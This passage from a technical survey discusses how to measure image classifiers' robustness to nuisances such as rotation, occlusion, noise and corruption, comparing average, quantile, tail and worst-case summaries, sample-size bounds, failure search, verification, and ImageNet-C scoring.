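where $\Theta$ is the range of perturbations. A ball of radius 1 around the origin always contains them, so $R$ can't exceed 1. If $n$ embeddings add up to zero, their average squared distance from any centre $c$ is $1+\|c\|^2$, so at least one of them is at distance 1 or more, and $R$ must equal 1. Adding perturbations can enlarge the smallest ball or leave it as it is, which gives monotonicity.

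In practice the worst-robustness property made almost no difference, because embeddings of edited images never spread far enough for it to matter. Across nine perturbations, the correlation between the average value and the loss of accuracy was 0.89 to 0.94 for both DivergenceRadius and the cosine measure. These correlations compare perturbations within one model at a time, so they show that the radius can identify the most harmful edits, but not that it can rank models. A tester who samples too few settings of a perturbation will underestimate the radius. With JPEG compression, the radius levelled off at about five evenly spaced quality settings or 20 random ones.

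In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) propose two deliberately informal requirements for a robustness score. It should never rise as the shift gets stronger, and it should distinguish models only by their response to the shift. They argue that accuracy generally meets the first requirement but fails the second. A perfect classifier and one that always gives the same answer are both unaffected by any shift, yet their accuracies differ. With two equally common classes, the constant classifier and random guessing both have 50% accuracy, although only the random guesser's answers are unstable. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so it doesn't change when a model gives the same answer with less confidence.

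Their alternative, Posterior Agreement, compares a model's class probabilities on the original and shifted images. If $p_{ij}$ and $p'_{ij}$ are the probabilities of class $j$ for image $i$ before and after the shift, and there are $N$ images and $K$ classes,

$$\mathrm{PA}=\max_{\beta\ge0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\Big(K\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_{ij}\,p'_{ij}\Big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter. Sharp probabilities raise the score where the two predictions agree and lower it where they disagree, so the best $\beta$ depends on how often they agree. The score runs from 0 to $\ln K$ and requires no labels.

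When there are two classes and every prediction has the same confidence, the Posterior Agreement formula is easy to solve. If the shift changes a share $m$ of the predicted labels, up to one half, the score is $\ln2+m\ln m+(1-m)\ln(1-m)$. This is 0.69 when no labels change, 0.37 when 10% change and 0 when half change. In this case, Posterior Agreement is consistency on another scale, and it adds information only when confidence varies.

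Carvalho and colleagues tested Posterior Agreement on coloured pictures of handwritten digits in which they could change five factors, such as hue and position. When they changed all five, accuracy fell further, but Posterior Agreement stayed about the same or rose slightly. If changing more factors counts as a stronger shift, a rise conflicts with their requirement about stronger shifts. They conclude that the two measures complement each other.

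Their model-selection experiment is better evidence that the score is useful. They trained networks on data in which hue partly predicted the label, then used either validation accuracy or Posterior Agreement to choose when to stop training. With a training method designed to ignore such cues, accuracy on shifted images was 1.8 to 13.0 points higher when they used Posterior Agreement than when they used validation accuracy. With ordinary training, the difference ranged from −2.8 to +16.6 points.

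Tibo and colleagues go furthest in separating robustness from accuracy by postulating that a constant classifier is always maximally robust. Posterior Agreement and DivergenceRadius also give a constant classifier their best possible value, so the published lists agree on this point and contradict the requirement that correct answers should raise the score. The disagreement is partly about the word "robustness", which these authors use for stability alone, but a buyer needs correct answers under either definition.

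### Averages and worst cases

Liu's monotonicity property rules out every ordinary average. Suppose a model labels 50% of mugs correctly when they are tilted by 30 to 90 degrees. If the tester adds tilts of 0 to 30 degrees, where the model is right 95% of the time, and weights all angles equally, average accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, even though the same model is now tested on a wider range of tilts. A worst-case score, which counts only the images that the model gets right at every angle, can't rise when angles are added. But it gives an angle that occurs once in a million photographs the same weight as upright.

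This conflict is logical. Suppose a score equals accuracy $a(\theta)$ when the range contains a single nuisance value, and never rises when the range widens. Every range $\Theta$ contains each of its own values, so

$$\mathrm{score}(\Theta)\ \le\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}a(\theta).$$

An average weighted by how often each angle occurs is higher than this minimum unless the model is equally accurate at every angle that occurs. No single number can therefore both reflect frequency and give the worst case, but a tester can report an average over a stated distribution and a worst case over a stated range.

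An average can still satisfy a weaker rule, closer to the one Carvalho's team propose. If accuracy falls steadily with severity, the average always drops when severe values become more common.

The worst case is also not always the more sensitive warning. Ibrahim's team increased the bias in nine steps, including the three in the table, and averaged the results over three runs. The average loss on redrawn images rose in 8.7 of the nine steps, the worst-case loss in 7.3 and the loss on original images in 6.3. With only nine steps, the gap between the average and the worst case is small, but it gives no reason to report the worst case alone.

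### Stable but useless models

Shi and Manduchi, in *Invariant Operators, Small Samples, and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, describe the "paradox of the trivial invariant", an operation that maps every input to the same value, so no nuisance affects it. Training can produce something very close to this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to make its embeddings less sensitive to JPEG compression. When they optimised for stability alone, the radius improved to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 68.4% to 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When they also kept the embeddings of unedited images close to those from the original model, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%.

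Even an untrained network can look stable. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and measured how much the class probabilities changed. The probabilities changed far less in networks with random weights than in trained networks, including some trained networks with an architecture built for rotation. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network is insensitive to its input.

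For the representations inside the network, they divided the change under rotation by the average distance between different images. On this measure, the untrained networks were much less stable than the trained ones. DivergenceRadius has no such division, so a model whose embeddings all lie in a small region gets a small radius. *BRUCE* has a different safeguard, a term that measures how varied a model's answers are across the test set.

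These corrections can detect a constant model, but no score computed without labels can guarantee correct answers. Suppose a perfect classifier's outputs are swapped so that it calls every mug "bucket" and every bucket "mug". Its consistency, confidence and variety of answers do not change, but its accuracy on mugs and buckets falls to zero. It is therefore also logically impossible for a score to ignore correctness and still be higher for correct answers.

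Reporting test accuracy with consistency solves this problem, because together they set a minimum for accuracy under the nuisance. Tibo and colleagues prove a version of this minimum that allows for nuisances that sometimes change the correct label, by subtracting the share of such cases. If 2% of mugs are so well hidden that the label no longer holds, a model with 80% test accuracy and 90% consistency is guaranteed 68% accuracy under the nuisance, instead of 70%. At 60% consistency the guarantee falls to 38%, and the tester would do better to measure accuracy under the nuisance directly.

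### Removing test accuracy from the score

*BRUCE* computes the relative loss of accuracy, or one minus retention, to isolate the effect of a nuisance. Suppose model G scores 90% in clear weather and 72% in fog, and model H scores 50% and 45%. G loses 20% of its accuracy and H only 10%, so H counts as more robust even though it is less accurate in both conditions. The drop in percentage points has the same flaw, as with models E and F. Deng and colleagues consider it useful for studying a single model but of limited use for comparing several.

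Any score that removes test accuracy entirely must give the top mark to every model that the nuisance doesn't affect, whatever the model's accuracy. It would therefore rank a model with 50% accuracy in both clear weather and fog above one with 90% in clear weather and 85% in fog. Taori and colleagues paired effective robustness with relative robustness for a similar reason.

The engineer still needs the relative loss, since a model can become less sensitive to a nuisance by discarding useful information. Shi and Manduchi give an example with two classes that differ in two measurements. A classifier that ignores one measurement is unaffected by nuisances that change only that measurement, but its lowest achievable error is 40%, compared with 36% when using both. Ignoring the measurement helped only with fewer than about 11 training examples.

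Reporting test accuracy alongside accuracy under the nuisance meets both needs. The engineer can compute the relative loss from the two numbers, and the buyer can see that G beats H in both conditions. When neither model wins in both, the better choice depends on how often the nuisance occurs. A model with 92% accuracy in clear weather and 60% in fog gives more correct answers than a model with 88% and 75% only if fog affects less than about 21% of images.

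## Should one nuisance be summarised by its average, a quantile or the worst case?

Accuracy under rotation is already a summary, because it combines results from many angles. Suppose a tester rotates each of 100 images to ten angles and checks two models on all 1,000 cases. Model P is wrong at exactly one angle for every image. Model Q is wrong at all ten angles for ten images and always right on the other 90. Both are right in 900 cases, but other summaries of the same results give them very different scores, and some favour P while others favour Q.

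| Summary | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all angles | 90% | 90% |
| Images right at every angle (worst case) | 0% | 90% |
| Images right at 90% or more of the angles (10% tolerance) | 100% | 90% |
| Average over each image's worst fifth of angles | 50% | 90% |

### Formulas

Let $r(x)$ be the share of nuisance values at which the model labels image $x$ correctly, weighted by how often each value occurs:

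$$r(x)=\Pr_{\theta\sim p}\big[f(T_\theta(x))=y\big].$$

For P, $r(x)$ is 0.9 on every image. For Q, it is 1 on 90 images and 0 on ten.

Average-case robustness is the mean of $r(x)$ over images. Fawzi and Frossard use the model's confidence in the correct label, $p_f(y\mid\cdot)$, instead of counting right answers:

$$\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p}\big[p_f(y\mid T_\theta(x))\big].$$

The two versions can rank models differently. A model that is right at every angle with 60% confidence scores 0.6 on the confidence version, while a model that is right in 90% of cases with full confidence scores at least 0.9, although it makes more mistakes.

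Worst-case accuracy over a range $\Theta$ needs no nuisance distribution, only the range:

$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(T_\theta(x))=y\ \text{ for every }\theta\in\Theta\big].$$

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a measure between the two. An image passes if the model is right on all but a share $\rho$ of the nuisance values, and the score is the share of images that pass:

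$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\Pr_{x}\big[r(x)\ge 1-\rho\big].$$

This $\rho$ is a tolerance, unrelated to effective robustness. The measure depends on a quantile of each image's results, because it ignores the worst share $\rho$ of angles and requires success on the rest. Its weakness is a sharp threshold. P scores 100% with a tolerance of 10% and zero with a tolerance of 9%.

Averaging over the worst angles avoids this threshold. Robey and colleagues borrow the idea from finance, where conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a loss $L$, it equals

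$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{t}\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Let $L$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and suppose the model is wrong at a share $m=1-r(x)$ of the angles. Then $t=0$ gives $m/\alpha$, $t=1$ gives 1, and no other $t$ gives less than the smaller of these. Accuracy over the worst share $\alpha$ of angles is therefore

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{1-r(x)}{\alpha}\Big),$$

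which the tester then averages over images. For P and the worst fifth of angles, this is $1-0.1/0.2=50\%$. It rises to 90%, the ordinary average, when $\alpha$ is 1, and falls to zero when $\alpha$ is 0.1. P can thus score 100% with a 10% tolerance and 0% on the worst tenth of angles, because the tolerance ignores exactly the angles that the tail average measures.

### Which summary suits which use

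The choice depends mainly on how many times the system sees each object and who controls the angle. A sorting machine that photographs each parcel once, at whatever angle it lands, will make the same number of mistakes with P as with Q, so the average is the right summary for its owner.

A smuggler at an airport can look for an angle at which the scanner misses an object in a suitcase, so the worst case is the relevant summary. Such an angle exists for every object if the scanner uses P but for only one in ten if it uses Q, so Q is much better. The worst case also suits a machine that checks an object continuously as it turns and must never give a wrong answer.

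P is better if the machine takes ten photographs of each object from different angles and uses the majority answer. P is right in nine photographs out of ten, so its majority answer is always correct, while Q still gets ten objects wrong. A tolerance suits this use, and the voting rule can determine its size. A simple majority would allow a tolerance of just under 50%.

The average over the worst angles is useful when failures at difficult angles are serious but nobody can justify an exact tolerance for them. It falls gradually as failures become more common, so a small change in the model can't move the score from 100% to zero.

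Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) make a similar distinction in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. They see worst-case robustness as a security concern, and think that the share of an input's neighbourhood in which the prediction stays the same is more useful for understanding and debugging a model. In their example, the model fails in 1% of one image's neighbourhood and 99% of another's. An engineer using a worst-case test would rate both images as equally vulnerable and have no reason to start with the second.

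None of the four summaries shows whether P fails at the same angle on every image. If it always fails at 90 degrees, its accuracy there is zero, and the owner can move the camera or add training images at that angle. If the failures are spread evenly over the ten angles, accuracy is 90% at each of them and neither remedy will help much. A plot of accuracy against angle distinguishes the two cases. "Worst-case accuracy" can therefore be ambiguous. When P's failures are spread evenly, its accuracy at the worst angle is 90%, but the share of images it gets right at every angle is zero.

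### Small rotations and shifts

The gap between the average and the worst case can be very large in real networks. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and versions of ResNet on the other two datasets.

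A grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on each image, 775 in all. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 775. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a single random combination, the most damaging of ten random ones, and a gradient search that adjusted the angle and shifts in 200 small steps. The table shows the standard networks' accuracy in per cent.

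| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random combination | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Grid search, both | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On MNIST, for about three-quarters of the digits, some combination of rotation and shift within a small range leads to a wrong answer. The average doesn't show this, because a random combination lowers accuracy by only 5 points.

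The ten-draw results show that failures concentrate on some images, as they do in model Q. On ImageNet, the network misclassified 24% of the original images. If it had also failed on those images at every combination, and its remaining failures had been spread evenly over the other images, it would have classified only about 12% of images correctly on all ten random draws, but it classified 47.8% correctly. Engstrom and colleagues also counted failures directly and found that most images failed at only a few combinations, but a significant fraction failed at a fifth of them or more. The networks therefore resemble model P on some images and model Q on others.

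Rotating or shifting an image pushes some pixels out of the frame and leaves black areas, which could explain the failures. To check, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in the frame, and trained networks on these bordered images. Accuracy under the grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Missing pixels are therefore not the main cause, although both versions of the test contain black areas that a tilted camera would not produce.

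A developer who looks only at the average can also misjudge a remedy. Training the ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted images raised its accuracy on random combinations from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy under the grid search rose by only 1.5 points and accuracy on the original images fell by 10 points. Training on the worst of ten random rotation-and-shift combinations applied to each image worked much better. Grid-search accuracy rose to 52.8% and accuracy on random combinations to 73.2%, with no loss on the original images, but training was about six times slower.

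Engstrom and colleagues also tried majority voting over several random transformations of the input image. For the standard ImageNet network, this raised grid-search accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% but lowered accuracy on the original images by 2.8 points. On MNIST, it lowered grid-search accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. Voting can only help on images for which the network labels most nearby versions correctly.

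These networks are old, but newer ones show a smaller gap of the same kind. DINOv2, for example, showed one when Shifman and Weiss shifted images by up to nine pixels.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance can change which model ranks first. Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise, kept within a small limit, to the pixels. Such noise is not a structured nuisance, but the scores show how the measures behave. In the table, adversarial training uses the most damaging pixel change the trainer can find for each image. The last row is their own method, which trains on the CVaR of the loss. Values are in per cent.

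| Training | Original images | Random noise | 10% tolerance | 1% tolerance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| CVaR | 93.8 | 93.8 | 91.5 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training scores higher than adversarial training at a 10% failure tolerance but lower at 1%. The CVaR method scores best at both tolerances and worst under attack, so tolerating even a 1% failure rate is a very different requirement from tolerating no failures.

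Robey and colleagues explain part of this difference with a setting like the one Miller and colleagues used, in which two classes lie around opposite centres in a space with $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, random noise rarely pushes a point far towards the other class, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line between the centres. The extra error of the best robust linear classifier shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any tolerance above zero, but it does not vanish when the tolerance is zero. This argument gives little reason to expect harmful rotations to be rare, because rotation has at most three parameters and a harmful range of angles can easily make up several per cent of all angles.

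A second choice is whether to count images that the model gets wrong even without the nuisance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) exclude them in their benchmark, *PRBench*. They trained 229 models on seven datasets, applied random pixel noise, and reported both the average and the share of images within a tolerance. They conclude that adversarial training usually improves both scores more than methods designed for random noise do, and suggest that the latter may have limited practical use.

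The conclusion depends partly on leaving those images out. The table shows average accuracy under noise for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The columns for all images show the share that the network gets right both before and after the noise, which is the benchmark's score multiplied by test accuracy. The noise radius is 0.03 for mild noise and 0.12 for strong noise.

| Training | Original images | Mild, initially correct only | Mild, all images | Strong, initially correct only | Strong, all images |
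|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

Under mild noise, the adversarially trained network scores best on images that were initially classified correctly but worst on the full set of images. A buyer who expects mild noise would get about ten more wrong answers per hundred images by choosing it over the network trained on random noise. Under strong noise, adversarial training is better by both measures, so the benchmark's conclusion holds there.

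Zhang and colleagues argue that a model should get no credit for staying wrong, and they criticise Robey's code for including images the model initially misclassifies. But Robey's published formula compares each answer with the correct label, so an image the model keeps misclassifying counts as a failure. Including such images is a legitimate way to measure how often the model will be right.

### Distance to the first failure, and the curve over severity

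The four summaries in the first table ignore how far each angle is from upright. Suppose the ten angles are 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 degrees. A model that fails on every image at 3 degrees and at no other angle gets the same four scores as one that fails on every image only at 30 degrees. Someone whose camera tilts slightly would much prefer the second model.

One remedy is to find the smallest transformation that changes the label of each image and average its size over images. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, developed such a measure for geometric transformations. When a transformation combines a rotation with a shift, they need a common scale for degrees and pixels, and they use the change in the image itself. Starting from the untransformed image at $\theta_0$, the size of a transformation $\theta$ is the length of the shortest path through the transformed images in between:

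$$d(\theta_0,\theta)=\min_{\gamma}\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^{\top}G_{\gamma(t)}\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, $\dot\gamma$ is its rate of change, and the matrix $G$ converts a small change in angle or position into a change in the picture. Rotating a plain disc about its centre has size zero, because the picture stays the same. The Fast Marching algorithm finds the shortest paths. Fawzi and Frossard used this measure to quantify how much convolutional networks gain from additional layers and from training on transformed images.

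The distance to the first failure contains no information about larger transformations. A model that fails at 3 degrees and nowhere else gets the same score as one that fails at every angle from 3 degrees upwards. Averaging the distances over images loses more information, so Bosman, Münz and colleagues keep the whole distribution in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*. The share of images whose first failure lies beyond a given size is the worst-case accuracy over all transformations up to that size, so one set of distances gives the worst-case accuracy for every range.

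Their results show that a single range can mislead, because the ranking of two networks can reverse when the range changes. They tested small MNIST networks with pixel changes up to a limit $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.012$, one network had a worst-case accuracy of 94.8% and another 93.9%. At $\varepsilon=0.04$, the first had 40.4% and the second 71.9%.

Another remedy is to plot ordinary accuracy against severity and compute the area under the curve. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, do this for occlusion. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at severity $s_i$, joining the points with straight lines and dividing by the width of the range gives

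$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{s_n-s_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(s_{i+1}-s_i)\,\frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}.$$

The area under the curve of accuracy against severity is an average that gives every severity the same weight. Gijzen and colleagues used foliage, smoke or rubble to cover up to 90% of each photograph in a set showing 196 kinds of car. Their system estimates how much of the image is covered, paints the covered part grey and passes the picture to a network trained for about that much occlusion. The system raised the area under the curve by 18.5 points compared with a network trained on images covered with vegetation, and by 23.7 points compared with one trained on clear images.

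The equal weights favour models that cope with severe occlusion. Suppose model R is right on 95%, 90%, 40% and 5% of images when 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% of each image is covered, while model S is right on 75%, 65%, 55% and 45%. Both have an area of 60% over the full range. Up to 30% occlusion, a range that includes many everyday scenes, the area is 92.5% for R and 70% for S. Gijzen and colleagues found that no single network was best at every severity, so accuracy curves also cross in practice.

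The type of occluder also affects the curve. With the same share of the image hidden, foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke did, and plain grey shapes lowered it less than textured ones. The area under a curve measured with grey boxes will therefore probably overestimate a model's robustness to foliage.

### How many images and angles an average needs

A tester can estimate the average by drawing a new image and a new angle each time. If these pairs are independent, the bound for test accuracy also applies, with pairs in place of test images. The estimate's error is at most $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of pairs $n$ reaches $\ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$, which is about 18,400 for an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many parameters the nuisance has, so occlusion by three rectangles, which has twelve parameters,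 needs no more pairs than rotation.

Testers usually have a limited set of images and apply several nuisance values to each. Fawzi and Frossard claim that if the nuisance distribution is the same for every image, only the product $MN$ of the number of images $M$ and the number of nuisance values per image $N$ matters, so it can replace $n$. They suggest that about 100 images and 100 nuisance values per image are enough for a very accurate estimate.

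This claim appears to be wrong. With a single image and 18,400 angles, the tester learns $r(x)$ for that image very precisely but nothing about the others. For model Q, the estimate would be 100% or 0%, when the true average is 90%. Fawzi and Frossard's proof treats all the results as independent because the angles are drawn independently of the images. But two results from the same image are usually dependent, since the model tends to classify an easy image correctly at many angles.

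If the tester draws new angles for each image, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{MN},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of $r(x)$ between images and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance of the results within an image. For P, $\sigma_B^2$ is zero and the claim holds. For Q, $\sigma_W^2$ is zero and more angles per image don't help at all. With 100 images and 100 angles each, the standard error is 0.3 points for P and 3 points for Q.

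Fawzi and Frossard also prove a safe version of the bound, which requires $M$ itself to reach $\ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$. They intended it for nuisance distributions that vary from image to image, but it holds in general. Their MNIST experiment used 1,000 images and 1,000 transformations of each. The safe bound limits the error to 4.3 points, whereas the product rule would give a limit of 0.14. The actual error is probably smaller than the safe limit, because the bound covers even the least favourable model. Adding dropout raised some of their scores and lowered others, but by at most one point, which is too little to distinguish from sampling error using the safe bound.

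New images are therefore more useful than new angles for estimating an average. A tester who has 10,000 images and can run the model 10,000 times should use each image once.

A tolerance or a tail average needs many angles per image, because the tester has to estimate $r(x)$ for each image separately. Suppose a model fails on an image at 2% of angles, and the tester draws 100 random angles and allows one failure for a tolerance of 1%. The image will wrongly pass about 40% of such tests. Han and colleagues report that estimates for single images took around 10,000 random draws to settle in small networks under Gaussian noise. They speed up the estimates by approximating the network near each image with a linear function, for which the chance of a changed label is much easier to compute. The approximation gets worse as the noise gets stronger.

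### Searching for rare failures

The worst case is the hardest summary to estimate, because a single missed failure makes it wrong. If a model fails at a share $m$ of nuisance values, $k$ random draws find at least one failure with probability $1-(1-m)^k$. When $m$ is 1%, ten draws find a failure 9.6% of the time and 300 draws find one 95% of the time. If a model fails at 1% of angles on every image, its true worst-case accuracy is zero, but a tester who draws ten angles per image would report about 90%.

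A grid is more systematic but still leaves gaps. Engstrom's angles were 2 degrees apart, so if a network failed only on one randomly placed stretch of 0.6 degrees, which is 1% of a 60-degree range, the grid would miss it about 70% of the time. The shifts on ImageNet were 12 pixels apart, although Shifman and Weiss later found that a one-pixel shift can change the predicted label. The true worst-case accuracy of Engstrom's networks may therefore be lower than the table shows. Finer grids soon require too much computation when a nuisance has many parameters. Three occluding rectangles are described by twelve numbers, and a grid with five values for each has 244 million points per image.

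Gradient search avoids testing every value. It computes how the model's loss responds to a tiny change in angle or position, moves in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. This method reliably finds damaging pixel patterns, but it worked poorly on rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient search did slightly less damage than a single random combination of rotation and shift.

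Engstrom and colleagues explain this by plotting the loss against angle and shift. The surface has many low peaks, and the search stops at a nearby one. On MNIST it also has large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. Failing angles often form separate stretches, so a model can misclassify an image at 10 and 20 degrees but classify it correctly at 15. When the search changes pixels directly instead, the many peaks it can reach tend to have similar heights, so it matters little which one it finds.

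Fawzi and Frossard use the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that needs no gradients. Its aim is to visit each nuisance value in proportion to

$$\pi(\theta)=\big(1-p_f(y\mid T_\theta(x))\big)\,p(\theta),$$

which is large where the value is common and the model gives the correct label little probability. From its current value $\theta$, the walk proposes a nearby value $\theta'$ and moves there with probability

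$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\pi(\theta')}{\pi(\theta)}\Big).$$

This assumes that a step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse. Suppose the model gives the wrong labels a total probability of 0.1 at the current angle and 0.4 at the proposed angle, and the proposed angle is half as common as the current one. The ratio is $(0.4\times0.5)/(0.1\times1)=2$, so the walk moves to the proposed angle. It would accept the reverse step half the time, so it can leave a low peak where a gradient search would stop.

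On MNIST, the walk found small changes that made the most robust network mistake a 2 for a 7, an 8 or a 3, although that network's average confidence in the correct label was 0.96 under mild transformations. When failures are rare, the walk finds them much faster than independent draws from $p(\theta)$, but it can stay in one failing region for a long time if the others are far away. It doesn't estimate how common failures are, so it can give an engineer examples but can't replace the average.

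### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification is the only one of these methods that can show that an image has no failures within a range. A verifier analyses the network's equations to prove that every allowed change leaves the label intact or to find one that doesn't, but it can run out of time or memory before doing either.

Bosman and colleagues allowed one hour on a processor core for each query. To locate the first failure for an image, they repeated the query at different limits, in steps of 0.002. About 2% of cases ran out of time or memory, even though the images were MNIST digits. The amount of computation also restricted the study to three small networks and 1,000 images each from the training and test data. A network for colour photographs is far larger, and the time needed can grow very quickly with network size.

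Robustness can be much easier to verify for simple nuisances than for arbitrary pixel changes. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) studied networks whose internal units output only $-1$ or $+1$. They asked whether covering part of an image with a rectangle of a given size can change the network's label. If each pixel in the rectangle can take its own value, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. If the rectangle has a single colour, a polynomial-time method exists.

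For a fixed position of the rectangle, the input to each first-layer unit has the form $m_kc+q_k$, where $m_k$ and $q_k$ are constants. As the colour $c$ increases, this expression changes sign at most once, at $c=-q_k/m_k$, so each unit switches at most once. Later layers depend on $c$ only through these units, so the network's output is constant between neighbouring switching points. With 1,000 units in the first layer, testing each switching point and one colour in every interval takes at most 2,001 runs and covers every possible colour. A 5-by-5 rectangle has 576 positions on an MNIST image, so about 1.15 million runs cover every position and colour for that image. This shortcut doesn't work for ordinary networks, because their units have continuous outputs.

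Verification and search can together bound worst-case accuracy when neither can determine it alone. Suppose a verifier proves that 70% of images have no failures, a search finds a failure on 25%, and neither settles the other 5%. Worst-case accuracy then lies between 70% and 75%.

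## How should results for different nuisances be combined?

A tester who has separate accuracies for noise, fog and occlusion still has to decide how many extra correct answers in fog make up for one more mistake under noise. Combining the three into any single score requires this choice, though testers often leave it unstated.

ImageNet-C has a widely used scoring rule. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital changes such as compression), and each comes in five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others, since fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. They therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

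$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A second score, relative mCE, measures how much each model gets worse. It subtracts the error on ordinary images before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

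For ImageNet-P, the benchmark of slowly changing image sequences, the score is based on consistency. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability for perturbation $p$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\ne f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big].$$

Noise frames have no natural order, so each is instead compared with the clean first frame. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and the average over ten perturbations is the mean flip rate (mFR).

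Because mFR does not depend on whether answers are correct, it can rank models differently from mCE. VGG-19, an older network, has a better mFR than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a worse mCE (88.9 against 84.7).

### Did ResNet-50 become less robust than AlexNet?

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, a large improvement on AlexNet's 100, but its relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that architectures had become better at classifying corrupted images mostly because they had become more accurate in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed or even declined.

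They also published AlexNet's average error under each corruption, so we can convert the scores back into error rates. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, AlexNet gets 78.9% of images wrong and ResNet-50 gets 61.0% wrong, an improvement of 17.9 points. On ordinary images, the error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, an improvement of 19.6 points. Because ResNet-50 improved slightly more on ordinary images, the gap between its error rates on corrupted and ordinary images is wider than AlexNet's, and relative mCE counts this as a loss of robustness.

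Other ways of measuring the loss give different verdicts on the same four error rates.

| Scale | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images | 78.9% | 61.0% | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy lost, in points | 35.4 | 37.1 | AlexNet |
| Retention | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |
| Corrupted error divided by ordinary error | 1.8 | 2.6 | AlexNet |
| Fall in log-odds of a correct answer | 1.58 | 1.60 | Almost equal |

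The difference in points favours inaccurate models. AlexNet, for example, gets only 56.5% of ordinary images right, so it can't lose more than 56.5 points. Retention corrects for this by dividing accuracy under the nuisance by ordinary accuracy, and on this measure ResNet-50 keeps a much larger share of its correct answers than AlexNet does. Dividing error under the nuisance by ordinary error penalises accurate models, because a model with few ordinary errors can easily double them. So the claim that "robustness in itself declined" is true only on some scales.

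ResNet-50's corruption error is below 100 for all 15 corruptions, which means it has lower error than AlexNet on each of them. Its overall error on corrupted images is therefore also lower than AlexNet's, whatever scale or weights are used to combine the results.

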